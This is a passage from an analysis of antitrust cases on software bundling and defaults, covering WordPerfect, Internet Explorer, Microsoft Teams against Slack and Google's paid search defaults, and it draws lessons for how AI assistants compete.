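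The case went to trial in 2011. Eleven of the twelve jurors would have found Microsoft liable, but the verdict had to be unanimous, and the judge then ruled for Microsoft. *Novell v. Microsoft Corporation* (Gorsuch, 2013) upheld that ruling on appeal. Novell had sued too late to claim that Microsoft monopolised office software, so it had to argue that the withdrawal protected the Windows monopoly.

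American law rarely requires even a monopolist to help its competitors. Gorsuch wrote that an exception requires an earlier, profitable arrangement between the companies, which Novell could show. It also requires evidence that the monopolist gave up short-term profit in a way that made sense only because it harmed competition. Novell had no such evidence. Microsoft might have sold slightly fewer copies of Windows, but it expected to earn more from Office, and the court counted the two together. The American Antitrust Institute, which asked for a rehearing, objected that this test excuses conduct in one market because it is profitable in another, even if the conduct has no other legitimate reason.

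The appeal court didn't decide whether the withdrawal had caused Novell's delay. The trial judge thought it hadn't. Novell could have used Microsoft's standard window for opening files, there was no evidence that it had complained at the time, and Quattro Pro was running late. By December 1995, resignations had left two people on Quattro Pro's main development team. But a Novell manager testified that the replacement code was the only thing holding up the release.

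WordPerfect had already lost most of its position among Windows users before Windows 95 appeared, so the withdrawal can't explain the original decline, though it may have made a recovery harder. WordPerfect 6.1 received good reviews in late 1994, and a Microsoft document presented at the trial included a warning that Lotus and WordPerfect had "largely caught up".

### File formats and Google's suite

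WordPerfect's file format had once been the standard for most documents, including those of the state of Utah, according to KSL's *Utah inventions*. This did little to stop customers from switching to Word, which could open and edit WordPerfect files. Spreadsheets were harder to replace because many businesses relied on macros, small programs inside a spreadsheet that carry out repetitive tasks, and would have had to rewrite them. Borland's Quattro could run Lotus 1-2-3 macros, but Borland removed the feature after Lotus sued.

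Once most people used Office, its file formats made it harder to switch to another product. A WordPerfect user has to worry about conversion for one document in five if a fifth of the people they exchange documents with have Word, and for nine in ten if nine-tenths do. A converted file may open correctly but lose part of its layout, so a lawyer who exchanges contracts has to check every version. A competitor's software therefore has to read its customers' old files and also save files that work properly in Office.

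In 2006, Google began offering a free word processor and spreadsheet that ran in the web browser. Several people could edit a document at once, and groups that used only Google's programs no longer had to send files back and forth. The programs could also open and save Office files. But Excel macros didn't run in Google's spreadsheet, and users often had to convert documents back to Word or Excel files for outsiders.

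Free programs made it easy to try an alternative, but large organisations still faced other switching costs. Microsoft also put Office in the browser and added shared editing. *Computer Chronicles Revisited 85* describes the current commercial word processor market as effectively a duopoly of Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. Google gained a lasting place in the market but didn't displace Office the way Office had displaced WordPerfect.

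### A new platform as an opening

Earlier changes of platform had also brought new leaders. WordStar led on CP/M, an earlier operating system, but lost to WordPerfect on DOS. Lotus 1-2-3 appeared for the IBM PC in January 1983 and was outselling VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet, by October. VisiCalc also ran on the IBM PC and cost about half as much, but reviewers thought 1-2-3 was much better. Neither Lotus nor WordPerfect owned DOS, so a challenger could win on a new platform without owning it.

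A new platform helped challengers because customers had to replace or relearn their programs anyway, so switching suppliers added less work. The challenger still needed a better product, and the old leader had to be slow to respond. Microsoft responded to the browser in time to keep most of its customers. AI assistants give challengers a weaker opening as long as people can use the assistants alongside Word and Excel.

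## Internet Explorer against Netscape

In 1995, Netscape's Navigator was the leading web browser and Microsoft's Internet Explorer was new and clearly worse. By the summer of 1998 the two had about equal shares of the market, and Microsoft went on to win nearly all of it. Microsoft had greatly improved its browser, but it had also given the browser away, built it into Windows and rewarded other companies for distributing it. The US government sued in 1998, and the evidence in *United States v. Microsoft* can be used to judge how much distribution mattered.

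### Why a browser threatened Windows

People chose Windows largely because so many programs ran on it, and developers wrote for Windows because so many people had it. A program written for Windows relies on its interfaces, so moving the program to another operating system takes work. Netscape's Navigator browser also had interfaces that programs could use, and it ran on more than 15 operating systems. A program that relied only on Navigator's interfaces would run on all of them. If there were enough programs like that, customers could choose an operating system on price and quality without worrying about what would run on it.

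In a May 1995 memo called "The Internet Tidal Wave", Bill Gates warned Microsoft's executives that Netscape's browser could become a platform for software and make the operating system less important. Netscape was also about to distribute Java, a Sun Microsystems technology for writing programs that run on many kinds of computer. The threat was still distant, since Windows 98 had nearly 10,000 interfaces for programs to use, while Navigator and Java together had fewer than 1,000, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Findings of Fact* (1999). But Carlton and Waldman's theory, in which a monopolist ties products to stop an add-on from growing into a replacement, requires only a plausible future rival.

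In June 1995, Microsoft first tried to persuade Netscape to build on Microsoft's internet interfaces in Windows 95 instead of offering its own, and offered early technical information in return. Netscape refused. Microsoft then withheld a necessary interface from Netscape until late October, and Navigator for Windows 95 missed most of the holiday selling season.

### How Microsoft distributed its browser

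Microsoft had planned to sell Internet Explorer in a package of extras for Windows 95, but decided to charge nothing for it. Netscape earned a significant part of its revenue from browser licences. The District Court thought Microsoft might have made the browser free anyway, since IBM had promised free browsing software with its operating system. But it found that the large sums Microsoft spent on getting other companies to distribute the browser made sense only as a defence of Windows.

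Microsoft also made the browser part of Windows. PC makers could not remove it from Windows 95, and from August 1996 Microsoft put browsing code in the same files as code that Windows needed to run. Windows 98 had no option to uninstall the browser and sometimes opened it even when the user had chosen another as the default. James Allchin, a senior executive, had pushed for this in December 1996. He asked colleagues who would win if Internet Explorer were as good as Navigator, and answered, "The one with 80% market share." Microsoft held back Windows 98 until the new browser was ready, although it knew that PC makers would miss Christmas sales.

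PC makers were always free to add Navigator, but Microsoft made this less attractive. It required them to keep the Internet Explorer icon and, from spring 1996, barred them from changing what customers saw when they first started a new PC. Some PC makers had used those opening screens to promote other browsers. Two browser icons could confuse beginners, who would then phone the PC maker for help, and three calls could wipe out the maker's profit on a machine. Compaq removed the Internet Explorer icon from some of its PCs, but put it back after Microsoft threatened to end Compaq's Windows licence.

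The other main route to users was through internet access providers, the largest of which was America Online (AOL). In March 1996, AOL agreed to build Internet Explorer into its software and to keep other browsers to at most 15 per cent of the copies it distributed. In return, AOL received free technology, engineering help and a place in a folder on the Windows desktop, even though Microsoft had a competing online service. AOL later gained about 970,000 new subscribers in a year through that folder, 11 per cent of its total. Microsoft also paid AOL to move existing subscribers to the new software. In the year to January 1998, the share of subscribers whose AOL software included Internet Explorer rose from 34 to 92 per cent.

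PC makers and internet providers therefore chose the first browser for most home users. Users could still download another, but this was slow over a modem, and the connection often failed partway through.

### Browser shares from 1996 to 1998

The District Court measured the change using Microsoft's internal estimates and data from AdKnowledge, a company that recorded which browsers loaded the adverts it delivered to websites.

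| Date | Navigator | Internet Explorer | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | Over 80% | About 5% | Microsoft's estimates |
| January 1997 | 77% | 20% | AdKnowledge |
| November 1997 | 55% | 36% | Microsoft's estimates |
| August 1998 | 48% | 49% | AdKnowledge |

In the second half of 1997, 57 per cent of new users already used Internet Explorer and 39 per cent used Navigator, so Internet Explorer's overall share was likely to keep rising.

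Microsoft's economic witness, Richard Schmalensee, preferred a survey in which Navigator's share stayed at 55 or 56 per cent for most of 1997 and Internet Explorer took its new users from other browsers. The court gave the survey no weight because many respondents had misunderstood the questions. Internet Explorer's rise was not in dispute, but Navigator's early lead may have been smaller than the table suggests. *An Analysis of the Government's Economic Case in U.S. v. Microsoft* points out that counts based on web traffic missed some activity by AOL subscribers, and that including subscribers to AOL and similar services lowers both companies' shares in 1996.

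### Separating distribution from quality

The District Court compared internet providers that had made different agreements with Microsoft. In January 1997, Internet Explorer's share was 22 per cent among subscribers to AOL and its subsidiary CompuServe, and about 20 per cent among subscribers to providers that had accepted no restrictions. By August 1998 it was 87 per cent in the first group and about 30 per cent in the second. Both groups could use the same two browsers, so browser quality can't easily explain a gap of about 57 percentage points.

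The groups also differed in other ways. AOL's subscribers tended to be beginners, who were less likely to replace the browser they were given. AOL also had a technical reason to choose Internet Explorer, which it could embed in its own software. Netscape did not yet have a version that allowed this. Even so, AOL would have preferred to offer Navigator to subscribers who wanted it, but it gave that up to get Microsoft's terms.

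The comparison mainly measures the effect of the deals with internet providers, not of bundling with Windows, because people in both groups bought PCs with Internet Explorer already installed. Among subscribers to the unrestricted providers, Internet Explorer gained only about ten points in 19 months, even though it was free and preinstalled and reviewers now rated it almost as highly as Navigator. The browser that opened when people went online seems to have mattered more than which browsers were on their PCs. But people replace their computers slowly, so the full effect of preinstallation would have taken longer to appear.

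Other evidence suggests that preinstallation had a large effect. Bresnahan and Yin (2005), in *Economic and Technical Drivers of Technology Choices*, studied how new versions of each browser spread, as well as the competition between brands. Comparing versions of the same browser largely removes the effect of brand loyalty. Internet Explorer 2 users, for example, could upgrade to the much better version 3 for free. If quality mattered most, they would have upgraded soon after its release, whereas if distribution mattered most, version 3 would have spread mainly as people bought new PCs. Bresnahan and Yin found that distribution with PCs had a larger effect than technical progress, and that it influenced the choice of brand as well as version.

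The quality of the browsers still mattered. Microsoft spent more than $100 million a year on Internet Explorer and expanded its team from five or six developers in early 1995 to more than 1,000 in 1999. Reviewers praised version 3 in late 1996, and some rated it as highly as Navigator, though *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* describes it as still slightly inferior. By late 1997, about as many reviewers preferred version 4 as preferred Navigator.

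The timing suggests that Internet Explorer had to be nearly as good as Navigator but didn't have to be better. New Windows PCs had included its weak early versions since 1995, yet Allchin put its share below 20 per cent at the start of 1997. Its growth accelerated after version 3, months before version 4 won a significant number of reviews. Even then, a Microsoft review called version 4 "fundamentally not compelling". The District Court concluded that Microsoft would probably not have caught up without improving the browser, but that improvement alone would have raised its share much less and more slowly.

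The comparison of internet providers starts after version 3 came out, so it can't show whether the same deals would have worked for a much worse browser. The closest parallel among AI assistants is a suite's assistant that most workers can't tell apart from the best one.

### What the courts decided

The trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, ruled against Microsoft in April 2000 and two months later ordered the company split into an operating system company and an applications company. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001) upheld the finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly in operating systems for Intel-compatible PCs but cleared some of Microsoft's conduct.

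| Area | Illegal | Not a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Price | None | Giving the browser away and paying internet providers for each user they signed up |
| Limits on PC makers | Bans on removing icons, changing the first start-up and most other changes to the desktop | Ban on programs that automatically replaced the whole desktop |
| Design of Windows | Leaving the browser out of the uninstall tool and mixing its code with Windows code | Overriding the user's default browser in some situations |
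| Exclusive deals | Deals with internet providers, software developers and Apple | Deals with websites |
| Java | Deals making Microsoft's version the default, misleading developers and threatening Intel | Developing a faster version that was incompatible with Sun's |

Microsoft escaped liability for overriding the user's default browser because it gave technical reasons that the government didn't rebut. It also wasn't liable for its deals with websites, because the government had not shown that they substantially reduced Navigator's use. On price, the court said that even a monopolist doesn't violate antitrust law by making an attractive offer, except in rare cases of predatory pricing, which the government no longer alleged.

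The legal issue with the exclusive deals was foreclosure, which means depriving a rival of the customers or access it needs to compete. Courts usually require an exclusive contract to foreclose roughly 40 or 50 per cent of a market before they find it illegal under the law on agreements, but the D.C. Circuit held that a monopolist's contracts can be illegal below that level. Netscape could still post disks or offer downloads, but Microsoft had closed off the cheapest and most effective ways to distribute its browser.

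The government had to show only that Navigator was a potential threat to Windows when Microsoft acted, and that excluding such threats could help preserve a monopoly. It did not have to prove that Navigator would have become a real alternative. But the court reversed the separate finding that Microsoft had tried to monopolise browsers, because the government had neither defined a browser market nor shown that new competitors would find it hard to enter.

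Jackson had also found the tie between Windows and Internet Explorer illegal *per se*, meaning illegal without any weighing of its benefits and harms. The appeal court sent this finding back because courts had little experience of software platforms that absorb new functions, and it thought an automatic rule could do serious harm. A new judge would have to apply the "rule of reason", which compares a practice's harm to competition with its benefits. The government dropped the claim in September 2001, so no court in the case decided whether the tie failed that test.

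The court also cancelled the break-up, because Jackson had held no hearing on the disputed facts about remedies and had given secret interviews to journalists during the case, and because the court had overturned some of his findings against Microsoft.

Microsoft and the Justice Department reached a settlement in November 2001, and a new judge approved a revised version a year later. The settlement required Microsoft to let PC makers and users hide Internet Explorer's icons and choose another default browser. Microsoft also had to disclose interfaces that its own browser and similar programs used, offer the largest PC makers uniform licence terms, and stop retaliating against PC makers that promoted competing software. The settlement restricted exclusive deals but let Microsoft keep the browser's code in Windows.

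### A temporary lead or a lasting defence

Internet Explorer had more than 90 per cent of the market in the early 2000s, and Microsoft released no major new version between 2001 and 2006. Mozilla, a project that began with Netscape's code, released Firefox in 2004, and Google released Chrome in 2008. By common counts of web traffic, Firefox passed Internet Explorer in Europe around the end of 2010, and Chrome passed it worldwide in 2012.

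This history supports the view that tying gives only a temporary lead. Internet Explorer was still free and came with Windows, but people left when better browsers became easy to get. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, argues that broadband changed how browsers reached users, and reports that downloads had accounted for only 5 per cent of Netscape's installations. Chrome succeeded partly because of its quality, but also because Google advertised it on its search page and paid other companies to distribute it.

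The opposite view is that the lead lasted long enough to protect Windows. The U.S. Department of Justice argued at the trial that Microsoft only had to stop any one competitor from becoming popular enough to serve as a platform for other programs, and didn't need to monopolise browsers. Gates had thought the AOL deal would be worthwhile if it lasted about two years. AOL's subscribers used software based on Internet Explorer from November 1996, and the deal bound AOL until January 2001.

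AOL agreed to buy Netscape in November 1998 for $4.3 billion in shares, but kept Internet Explorer as its browser. Its executives calculated that switching to Navigator would raise Netscape's market share from half to 65 per cent, but they didn't want to lose AOL's place on the Windows desktop. By then, developers had little reason to expect Navigator to become the standard.

Internet Explorer's lead in the browser market was temporary, but it lasted longer than Netscape did as a serious competitor. It is much less certain that the lead protected Windows from competition. Even the District Court found too little evidence that Navigator and Java would already have created real competition for Windows if Microsoft had behaved differently. When Chrome took the lead in 2012, Windows was still the dominant operating system on PCs, although many more programs ran in a browser.

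People could also install Firefox and Chrome on their own computers without asking anyone, an advantage that sellers of workplace software often lack. Many companies kept Internet Explorer for years after home users had switched away from it, because their internal websites worked only in that browser and their administrators decided what staff could install.

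## Microsoft Teams against Slack

Slack was the leading workplace chat program when Microsoft announced Teams in November 2016. By the middle of 2019 Teams had more daily users, and two years later a larger company bought Slack. Microsoft had added Teams to software that customers already used, as it had done with Internet Explorer, but employers rather than individual users usually chose the chat program. The Teams case is therefore a better guide than Internet Explorer to how businesses might choose AI assistants.

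### From Slack's lead to its sale

Slack sorts messages into channels, each for one team or project, and connects to many other companies' software. Teams offered similar chat along with meetings, calls and shared files. Microsoft included it in Office 365, the subscription version of its office suite, which it now sells mostly as Microsoft 365. Reuters' *Microsoft Takes Aim at Slack With New Messaging Service* (2016) reported that Office 365 had more than 85 million monthly business users and Slack had over 4 million daily users. Slack took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Microsoft that "all this is harder than it looks", as quoted in the business newsletter Stratechery.

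| Date | Daily users of Teams | Daily users of Slack |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Not yet released | Over 4 million |
| January 2019 | About 8 million | 10 million |
| July 2019 | 13 million | – |
| September 2019 | – | Over 12 million |
| November 2019 | 20 million | – |
| Early March 2020 | 32 million | – |
| April 2020 | 75 million | – |
| October 2020 | 115 million | – |

Microsoft first published a daily user figure for Teams in July 2019. Teams probably overtook Slack in the first half of that year, judging by GeekWire's estimate of the January figure from a Microsoft graph. Microsoft later switched to monthly figures, which are higher for the same level of use. *Collaboration Tools and their Role in Agile Software Projects* (2025) puts Teams at 270 million users in 2022, 300 million in 2023 and, most recently, 320 million a month.

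Slack was still growing when Teams overtook it. Its September 2019 user figure was about 37 per cent higher than a year earlier (The Register, 2019), so Teams can't have grown mainly by taking Slack's users. Slack also argued that its users were more committed. Those at paying customers stayed connected for about nine hours a day and actively used Slack for about 90 minutes, according to SiliconANGLE's *Slack claims 12M daily active users and greater engagement than Microsoft Teams* (2019). Adam Mansfield, an adviser to software buyers, wrote that Slack had challenged Microsoft to show that it was counting real use of Teams and not just adoption of Office 365.

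SiliconANGLE's *Slack's shares plunge as Microsoft Teams passes 20M daily active users* (2019) reported that Slack's shares fell 8.4 per cent on the day Microsoft announced that Teams had 20 million daily active users. Slack's chief executive, Stewart Butterfield, had told Fortune (2019) that a small company with real traction could beat a large one with many lines of business, as Google had beaten Microsoft in search. The comparison is imperfect, because anyone could try Google without asking an employer to pay for it.

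Slack complained to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, in July 2020. That December, Slack agreed to sell itself to Salesforce, which makes software for managing customer relationships, for $27.7 billion, a price Dina recalled in *Butterfield had one hour with Benioff before Salesforce bought Slack* (2026). The sale took about six more months to complete, according to *Salesforce* (2026) by Rodgers, a former Slack employee. The price shows that Teams had not destroyed Slack's business, but after the sale Slack no longer competed with Microsoft as an independent company.

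### Why employers used Teams

An employer with Office 365 had already paid for Teams. Slack's Pro plan cost $7.25 per user a month in 2024, so a company with 1,000 staff would spend $87,000 a year to add it. To justify that expense, Slack had to be worth at least $87,000 a year more to the company than Teams.

An administrator could also switch Teams on for all staff at once. Staff signed in with their existing accounts, saw their meetings in their Outlook calendars, and shared files through Microsoft's own storage. To introduce Slack, an administrator had to get a new supplier approved, create accounts, and connect Slack to the company's email and files. Slack's complaint also accused Microsoft of "force installing [Teams] for millions, blocking its removal", according to TechCentral.ie's *Slack’s EU antitrust complaint cites Microsoft anti-competitive Teams bundling* (2020).

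Stratechery argued in 2020 that Teams worked mainly by giving Microsoft's customers no reason to try Slack. They never found out whether Slack was better, and Microsoft didn't need to persuade anyone to leave it. Microsoft also had a large sales force, and it shared subscription revenue with the outside firms that set up software for smaller companies, so those firms earned more if their clients stayed with Microsoft.

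Some customers may have preferred Teams even without these advantages. Stratechery wrote in December 2018 that Slack was "massively better than Teams at chat", but chose to work in Teams because it kept conversations, files and other programs in one place. This is one user's opinion, but it shows that a program can be worse at its main task and still be the better choice overall. Microsoft owned Teams, Outlook and the file storage, so it could connect them as closely as it liked. The European case came to include the question of how much of that advantage came from good design and how much from giving rivals poorer access.

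Slack was stronger for communication between companies than within them. In 2019 it introduced channels that two organisations could share, and in 2020 it raised the limit to 20. Stratechery paid for both Microsoft 365 and Slack because it worked with four other companies through shared channels. In the model by Choi and colleagues, tying depends on customers using only one of the competing programs. Unlike a worker who talks only to colleagues, one whose clients are all on Slack has a reason to use both Slack and Teams.

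### Video calls, telephony and the pandemic

Teams may also have won because employers wanted more than chat. Microsoft (2025) says that it has offered communication tools in its suites since 2007, first with Office Communicator and then with Lync and Skype for Business. Nicoletti and Bernaschi explained in *Forensics for Microsoft Teams* (2021) that Teams replaced and extended Skype for Business and could connect to the ordinary telephone network. An employer that already used Skype for Business for its calls might have moved to Teams without considering Slack. When the pandemic sent office workers home, millions of them needed video meetings.

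Teams overtook Slack in 2019, so the pandemic can't explain how it took the lead. Its daily users roughly quadrupled between January 2019 and early March 2020, before most Western offices closed. But it then added another 83 million, reaching 115 million by October 2020. The timing is less useful for judging how much telephony and the move from Skype for Business contributed, because both were already bringing in users before the pandemic.

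The two accounts overlap. The pandemic explains why employers needed video meetings, but not why so many chose Teams. An employer that had to set up remote work within days would naturally look first at a program it had already paid for. But Zoom, which had no office suite, also grew enormously in those months, so customers were willing to add a separate product when they wanted it enough.

Records of what people did in Teams would help distinguish between the explanations. If many people only joined meetings, their employers may have used Teams for video and kept Slack for chat. The daily figures would then show a huge lead for Teams even where Slack had lost nothing. If employers dropped Slack or cancelled plans to buy it soon after Teams became available to them, that would suggest bundling was the cause.

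A better test would compare similar employers that did and didn't get Teams with their suite. If calls and meetings were the main attraction of Teams, many employers without it should have bought it separately at a realistic price. From 2023, Microsoft charged some new customers separately for Teams, which makes a comparison possible, but by then Teams was so widely used that many would have chosen it simply because their clients and suppliers used it.

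The research firm Cavell surveyed more than 400 people who make decisions about Teams in Britain and the United States. As McCann reported in *What Did Microsoft’s Teams Unbundling Really Achieve for the UCaaS Market?* (2026), 86 per cent had bought it as part of a Microsoft 365 bundle, and 84 per cent said they would have bought it as a standalone service. This somewhat supports the view that Teams won on its merits. But the survey left out employers that had chosen something else, and people who have used a product for years may overestimate how readily they would have paid for it at the start.

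Bundling probably helped Teams overtake Slack, and pandemic demand then greatly widened its lead. The public figures don't show how widely employers would have used Teams in 2019 if they had needed to pay for it separately.

### The European Commission's case

The European Commission announced a formal investigation on 27 July 2023, three years after Slack's complaint (European Commission's *Antitrust*, 2023). Two weeks before the announcement, a member of the European Parliament complained about the wait, noting that Microsoft's position had grown in the meantime (Yon-Courtin's *Slack antitrust complaint against Microsoft Teams*, 2023). Alfaview, a German maker of videoconferencing software, made a complaint similar to Slack's a week later.

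The European Commission's *Commission sends Statement of Objections to Microsoft over possibly abusive tying practices* (2024) set out the preliminary case in June 2024 that Microsoft was dominant worldwide in online office programs sold to businesses by subscription, namely the online versions of Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook. The Commission alleged that Microsoft had tied Teams to these programs since at least April 2019, around the time Teams overtook Slack.

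The alleged harm began with how Teams was distributed. Customers who subscribed to Microsoft's office suite had to take Teams, which gave it an advantage over rival products. Limits on how well those rivals could work with Microsoft's programs may have increased the advantage. The Commission thought this might have kept rivals from competing and innovating, at the expense of European customers. It was also concerned that Microsoft was protecting the suite from companies that sell individual programs, much as in Carlton and Waldman's theory.

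Tying requires two separate products, and it isn't obvious that Teams and the office suite qualify. Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2023) objected that video software has become indispensable for remote work, so separating it from other office software might seem arbitrary. Microsoft has long included communication tools in its suite, which supports this argument. But Slack and Zoom both had many customers who paid for communication software separately from their office suite, which counts against it.

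The Commission never ruled on these questions. On 12 September 2025 it accepted promises from Microsoft and made them legally binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts commitments offered by Microsoft to address competition concerns*. Such a decision doesn't conclude that a company broke the law, and Microsoft also avoided a potentially large fine, as the law firm Slaughter and May's *European Commission accepts commitments in respect of Microsoft Teams* points out. Slack and alfaview withdrew their complaints. Salesforce's president still said that the bundling had caused "many years of lost competition", Newsday reported, but a company that sued Microsoft for damages would have no Commission finding to rely on.

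### What Microsoft promised

Microsoft has to offer European customers its main suites without Teams at a lower price. Microsoft gives these minimum differences:

| Suites | Minimum price gap per user a month |
|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 and Office 365 E3 and E5 | €8.00 |
| Microsoft 365 Business Standard and Premium, Office 365 E1 | €3.00 |
| Microsoft 365 Business Basic | €1.50 |

Microsoft first offered to price Business Standard €2 lower without Teams than with it, and raised the difference to €3 after the Commission consulted competitors and customers. Microsoft must also charge at least €8 for the enterprise version of Teams when selling it separately. Otherwise, it could sell the cheaper suite and then add Teams for almost nothing.

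Any percentage discount on a suite with Teams must also apply to the version without it. This stops Microsoft from discounting the bundle more heavily, but the price difference between the two versions still shrinks as the discount grows. A customer that gets 25 per cent off both versions of E3 saves €6 by leaving out Teams, compared with €8 without the discount.

For five years, customers with multi-year contracts can drop Teams at their yearly order date and keep their percentage discount. Microsoft guarantees this only to customers who buy directly, so those who buy through a reseller depend on what the reseller offers.

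Microsoft's promises on interoperability, the ability of different companies' products to work together, address the other part of the complaint. Rival communication tools get effectively the same access as Teams to customers' data in Microsoft's email, file storage and sign-in systems. Their makers can also show the web versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint inside their own products and place their own buttons prominently in Microsoft's programs. Microsoft's May 2025 draft extended the data access to any data that Teams uses for its AI features. These rights apply only to competitors of Teams, not to AI developers in general, and Slack itself has since limited what outside AI tools can do with its customers' messages.

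Customers can export their Teams messages for use in another product. The promises on interoperability and data export last ten years, and the others last seven. An independent trustee monitors all of them, and if Microsoft breaks them, the Commission can fine it up to 10 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover without having to prove an antitrust infringement.

### Whether customers dropped Teams

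Microsoft began separating Teams from its suites in the European Economic Area and Switzerland in October 2023, before the Commission accepted these terms. The change didn't affect existing customers unless they made material changes to their subscriptions. Connelly noted in *Teams Split from Office Suites in Europe* (2023) that it was effectively a price rise for customers who needed both products.

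The worldwide change of April 2024 also let existing customers keep buying the bundle or take a suite without Teams for $2.25 less, according to Directions on Microsoft (2024). New customers had to buy Teams separately for $5.25. In November 2025, Microsoft introduced the wider price gaps worldwide but let new customers buy the enterprise bundle again.

The changes greatly affected the cost of replacing Teams with Slack. The table uses list prices for an existing customer on an enterprise plan outside Europe. Slack's 2024 prices are from TechCrunch and its 2026 prices are from McCann.

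| Terms | Saving from dropping Teams | Net cost of moving to Slack Pro | Net cost of moving to Slack Business+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams included, no discount for leaving it out | $0 | $7.25 | $12.50 |
| From April 2024 | $2.25 | $5.00 | $10.25 |
| From November 2025 | $8.55 | –$1.30 | $6.45 |

Such a customer can move to Slack's Pro plan without paying more only under the latest terms. Many large employers would need the Business+ plan for its sign-in and security features, and some would also need to buy a separate video or telephone service.

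Forrester's *Microsoft Unbundling Teams From Microsoft 365 Is Just A Sneaky Price Hike* predicted early on that rivals would gain little, because Zoom and Slack cost more than Teams and worked less closely with Microsoft's other products. The available figures fit that forecast but are weak evidence. ITPro's *Slack won the battle over Microsoft Teams unbundling* cites estimates by Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, that the Teams mobile app had about 19 million monthly users in both the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024. These figures leave out desktop users and end before the worldwide unbundling, and the earlier European unbundling did not affect most existing customers.

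McCann reports that Teams had more than 40 per cent of the market for collaboration software in late 2025, while Slack remained at around 13 per cent. These shares suggest that the first two rounds of unbundling had little effect. The third had only just begun, so the shares are almost no guide to its effect. The most direct evidence would be the number of customers who chose a suite without Teams, which Microsoft doesn't appear to have published.

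Cavell's research director, Patrick Watson, told McCann that the change "simply came too late", because Teams already had more than 300 million users and was deeply embedded in Microsoft's other programs. This is plausible, because in early 2019, when the two products had similar numbers of users, a price gap would have reached many employers that had not yet settled on either. By 2025 an employer that left Teams had to move years of messages, retrain its staff and replace its meeting links, the kind of work that had once discouraged Slack's customers from switching.

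The terms of 2023 and 2024 came late, but they also mostly exempted existing customers, and the $2.25 saving covered less than a third of the price of Slack's Pro plan. Their failure to move many customers doesn't show that a larger price gap would also fail, even at a late stage. It suggests that a regulator who wants a price gap to influence which AI assistant employers choose should set it before most employers have built their work around one assistant, and make it large enough to cover much of the price of a rival's product.

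The November 2025 terms are a better test, but still an imperfect one, because Microsoft began removing volume discounts from large customers at the same time. McCann cites estimates that this would raise their bills by 12 to 15 per cent at renewal, so a customer that drops Teams in 2026 may simply be trying to cut costs. Some large customers are also on three-year agreements and won't negotiate a full renewal under the new terms until late 2028.

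## Search and AI assistants on phones

An employee can rarely replace Teams with Slack, but almost anyone can install a new app on their own phone in under a minute. Most apps are free to try, and the person who chooses an app is usually the one who uses it. Better products should therefore win more often on phones than in offices.

ChatGPT became the most popular AI assistant without a phone platform behind it, which gives some support to the idea that a product can succeed without being the default on phones. Search supports the idea less, because Google pays other companies billions of dollars a year to be the default search engine, even though changing it on a phone takes only a few taps.

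### What Google paid to be the default

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google had paid Apple, Samsung, mobile networks and browser companies to make its search engine the default on their products. It spent $26 billion a year on these deals, according to the ruling (cited in Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, 2026). Apple received about $20 billion in 2022. The contracts covered about half of US searches, roughly the level at which courts usually begin to find exclusive deals illegal.

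Mehta called Google the best search engine in the industry, and even its critics agree that it first succeeded because of its quality. But he also cited an internal Google estimate from 2020 that it would lose 60 to 80 per cent of its searches on Apple's devices if it were no longer the default there. Google evidently didn't expect most iPhone owners to switch back to it.

Mehta ruled on remedies in September 2025. He banned exclusive contracts and extended the ban to Gemini so that Google couldn't repeat the arrangement with AI assistants. He also required Google to share some of its search data with competitors. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for default placement, partly because a ban on payments could badly hurt the companies that received them. A later order limited default contracts to one year.

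Vaheesan (2026) objected in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that Mehta and the judge in a separate case about Google's advertising tools had both found that Google broke the law, then let it keep the means of doing so. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

Both sides have appealed in the Google search monopoly case. Antitrust enforcers want the D.C. Circuit to keep the verdict but reverse the decision that lets Google continue sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The states argue that without a ban on paying to be the default, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google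 wants the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026).

Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that the Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026. They are still arguing in the lower court about how to carry out the existing remedies.

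### Paying people to try Bing

It is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour whether people like a default or have never thought about it. In Allcott and colleagues' sample, about 99 per cent of Chrome users searched mainly with Google, Chrome's default. Among the few who used Microsoft's Edge browser, 73 per cent searched mainly with Bing, Edge's default. But someone who likes Microsoft's products might have chosen both Edge and Bing on purpose.

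The researchers therefore ran an experiment. In March and April 2024 they recruited American adults from an online survey panel and paid them to install a browser extension that recorded their searches. Of the 2,354 people who installed it, 1,461 made enough searches, used one search engine consistently and stayed for the full two months. About 96 per cent of those 1,461 used Google, and the researchers randomly divided these Google users into groups.

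| Group | What the researchers asked of Google users | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Read about browser bookmarks | Bing's share stayed at about 1% |
| Active choice | Pick a default search engine, with help changing the setting | 1.2% switched to Bing |
| Paid trial | Use Bing for two weeks for $1, $10 or $25, then pick again | 33% of those who switched for $10 kept Bing |
| Default change | Make Bing the default for two days for $10, with no reminder afterwards | Among the 81% who accepted, Bing had 46% of searches after two months |

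The active choice removed nearly all the effort of switching, yet hardly anyone left Google. If people stayed mainly out of laziness, many more should have left. By contrast, 14 per cent of Bing users switched to Google when given the same choice, though this group had only 32 people.

The paid two-week trial shifted far more searches to Bing than active choice did. In the last week of the experiment, Bing had 22 per cent of searches in the group offered the trial and 2.5 per cent in the active choice group. The first figure includes people who turned the offer down, since those who accepted may have been more inclined to like Bing. In an exit survey of people who had kept Bing after the trial, 66 per cent said it was better than they had expected and 57 per cent said they had got used to it.

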